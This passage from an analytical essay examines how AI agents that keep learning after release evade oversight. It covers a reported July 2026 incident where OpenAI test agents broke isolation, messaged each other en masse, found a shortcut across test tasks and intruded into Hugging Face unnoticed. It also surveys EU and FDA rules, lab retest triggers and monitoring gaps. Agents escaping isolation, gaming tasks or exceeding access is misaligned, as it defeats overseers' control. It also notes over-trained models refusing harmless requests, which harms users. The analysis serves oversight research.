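| Within a session | The model's input | The session's log, if the operator stores it |
| Across sessions | Notes, files or stored logs | The notes, and their older versions if the harness keeps them |
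| Across copies | Shared memory, or messages between agents | Logs from every copy, which someone has to piece together |
| By updates to the weights | The weights | The training data, and the model before and after the update |

Learning within a session is the easiest to contain, since it ends when the operator clears the input. It is also easy to miss if the operator deletes the log at the same time. Notes last longer, but an operator can read them and remove any that are worrying. They are an incomplete record, though, because an agent writes down what it expects to be useful for its task, which may not be what a reviewer needs to know.

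When copies share what they learn, no single log shows the whole process. One agent may find half of a method and another the rest, and each log may look harmless on its own. The time-to-competence model also divides by the number of copies here, so learning takes the least time in the case where the logs are hardest to interpret.

Nobody can read a new skill from a model's weights, so overseers have to test for it. Developers can run those tests at each update, since they choose when to make one, and they can go back to the previous version. But a model can gain a new ability without any new activity in the world. Gou and colleagues took the gains a model got from a record in its input and moved them into its weights, without any further attempts at the tasks. On a set of text-adventure games, the updated model kept 93% of those gains, and the whole process used 57 times fewer attempts than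 a standard reinforcement learning method. A monitor that counted the agent's attempts would have shown no change while the ability became permanent.

### An incident with dates

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published accounts give unusually exact dates, which show how fast the agents shared their findings and how long the people in charge took to respond.

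Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' side for METR. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but on the evening of 8 July they began to exchange messages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly one every six seconds. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that within four hours the agents had found a shortcut that worked across the test's tasks. One agent later found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and hundreds were using it within hours.

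Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion while it was happening. According to OpenAI, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and an alert about related activity came on 19 July. Staff connected the two and began containment the next day, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Counting from the first message on 8 July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice and one more to act. The shortcut took four hours to learn, so the reaction margin was about minus 12 days.

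But people had seen warning signs earlier. On 26 May, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a test run but decided they did not need to stop the run. Containment came 55 days after the first of these signs. By that measure, the longest delay came after people had noticed the signs, because nobody with the authority to act understood how serious they were.

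The incident is better evidence about sharing between copies than about data efficiency. A thousand agents working at once can find things quickly even if each learns slowly. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test, so the 11 days don't reliably show how long a company would take to notice the same thing in a product.

### What the law requires of systems that learn

The EU AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, if they continue to learn after release. The rules rely on the conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider needs a new assessment if it makes a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended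 purpose.

Under Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, changes that result from a system's continued learning do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first one (European Commission, *Article 43*). Article 15(4) also requires limiting feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the input it learns from later (European Commission, *Article 15*).

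This approach moves the decision to before release, which is sensible when learning is fast, but how well it works depends on how the provider sets the limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, stresses that learning is exempt only while it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment, but also that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. A provider that sets wide limits will rarely have to repeat it.

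Even a change inside the limits can cause trouble elsewhere. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' surgical risk, and other software that uses those scores to set its alarms. The vendor retrains the scoring software as planned, and it becomes more accurate. The alarm software may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

These rules have only partly taken effect. The definition in Article 3 has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2026) does not list the part of the Act containing Article 43 among those postponed,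 so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. Article 43 can have little effect until the requirements that providers must check are in force.

A system already on the market by the later dates falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. It is doubtful whether learning alone would count as a design change, so an agent released in mid-2027 might keep learning for years without falling under the rules.

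The bigger gap concerns general-purpose agents, which are the most likely to learn an unplanned skill. CERRE points out that they usually have no conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging a change. New tools, data sources or instructions can alter the risk as much as retraining can, and an agent might end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose for it. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026.

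The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed version of the same idea for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided that each passes the tests in the plan. For example, a manufacturer could use a plan to retrain an image-reading program on scans from a new type of scanner, but not to start diagnosing a different disease.

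A plan like this works because the manufacturer knows what the device will learn. The developer of an agent that learns whatever comes up in its work cannot list in advance what it will learn, but could still list the abilities it must not acquire and the tests that would detect them.

### When AI companies test again

The largest AI companies also have safety frameworks with their own triggers for repeating tests. Most of these triggers depend on the size of the training run, the calendar or the release of a new version.

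The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The company measured the six months in calendar time because it had no better measure of what the improvements added. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on risk reports due every three to six months.

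OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

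An agent that learns by filling its memory uses no training compute and gets no new version number. OpenAI's clause on new features could apply when the company switches memory on, but it would not obviously apply again as the memory fills. Google DeepMind's trigger depends on somebody first finding a capability gain. A calendar rule applies regardless of how the agent learns, but with a test every six months, an agent that learned a dangerous skill in 17 hours could have it for nearly six months before the next test.

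### Whether fast learners are easy to correct

One argument is that data efficiency should reassure overseers, because an agent that can learn a bad habit from ten examples should be able to unlearn it from ten, whereas a slow learner would need long and expensive retraining.

This is partly right. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a few hundred examples of safe behaviour to a model's fine-tuning data made it substantially safer. Efficient learners could also help detect misbehaviour, since a monitor that learns from a handful of cases could soon recognise a new kind across a whole fleet.

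However, quick correction shortens only the time to act, which is two of the 39 days in the monthly review example. Even if correction were instant, the margin for the 17-hour learner would rise only from −38 to −36 days. People would still have to notice the problem and agree on what to do, and someone would have to find the first cases before a monitor could learn from them.

Correction can also generalize too far, as any learning from few examples can. In one of Li and colleagues' games, where players combine ingredients to make gems, an agent saw one combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Similarly, Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on too many safety examples refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

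A fast learner can also relearn what people have removed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests, despite its safety training. An agent that picked up a skill from a few experiences at work will probably have similar experiences if it returns to the same work. Correction lasts only if the overseers also change what the agent is exposed to, or give it a reason to behave differently that persists through further learning.

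### Re-testing, memory limits and staged release

One proposal is to re-test an agent after a set amount of experience instead of a set time. If a dangerous skill takes 1,000 attempts to learn, testing after every 500 guarantees a test before the agent learns it. Larger fleets would also be tested more often, which wouldn't happen on a fixed schedule. But a thousand copies that pool their experience make 500 one-minute attempts every 30 seconds on average. The agents would have to stop sharing until each test was over, so the rule would work mainly by slowing learning.

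Somebody also has to know that the skill takes 1,000 attempts. Developers could estimate this by testing how fast an agent improves, as well as how good it is at release, much as Li and colleagues did with their games. The choice of unit is a problem here, as it is in comparisons with animals, because ten informative attempts can teach more than a thousand routine ones. A limit on new attempts would not cover learning from stored experience, as in Gou and colleagues' method, so a sensible rule would also count weight updates and additions to shared memory.

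Limits on lasting memory lengthen the learning time instead. An operator could delete notes after a month, keep each customer's memory separate, or let copies share only entries that a reviewer has approved. How much such limits reduce performance depends on the model. Kimi K3 learned much better from full logs than from short written lessons, gaining 16.9 points rather than 14.8 and averaging 48.0 rather than 40.4. For Claude Opus 5, the lessons worked about as well as the logs, with averages of 48.8 and 48.2. If that holds for other strong models, operators could require short notes that people can read, with little loss in performance. The limits apply only to memory that the operator knows about, though, and the agents in the OpenAI incident shared what they learned through a channel that nobody had set up for that.

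Staged release, which means giving an agent to a few users first and to more later, offers little protection against skills that slow learners acquire in use. If a single machine needs 694 days to learn a skill, it will show no sign of it in a one-month trial. The skill will appear only after the wider release, when a thousand machines together can learn it in 17 hours. A learner that is a thousand times more data-efficient needs only 17 hours on one machine, so the skill would appear during the trial, while there are few copies to stop. This is the one respect in which better data efficiency clearly helps overseers, and it helps only if the trial includes the kind of work that teaches the skill and the developer tests the agent again at the end of the trial, with its memory intact.
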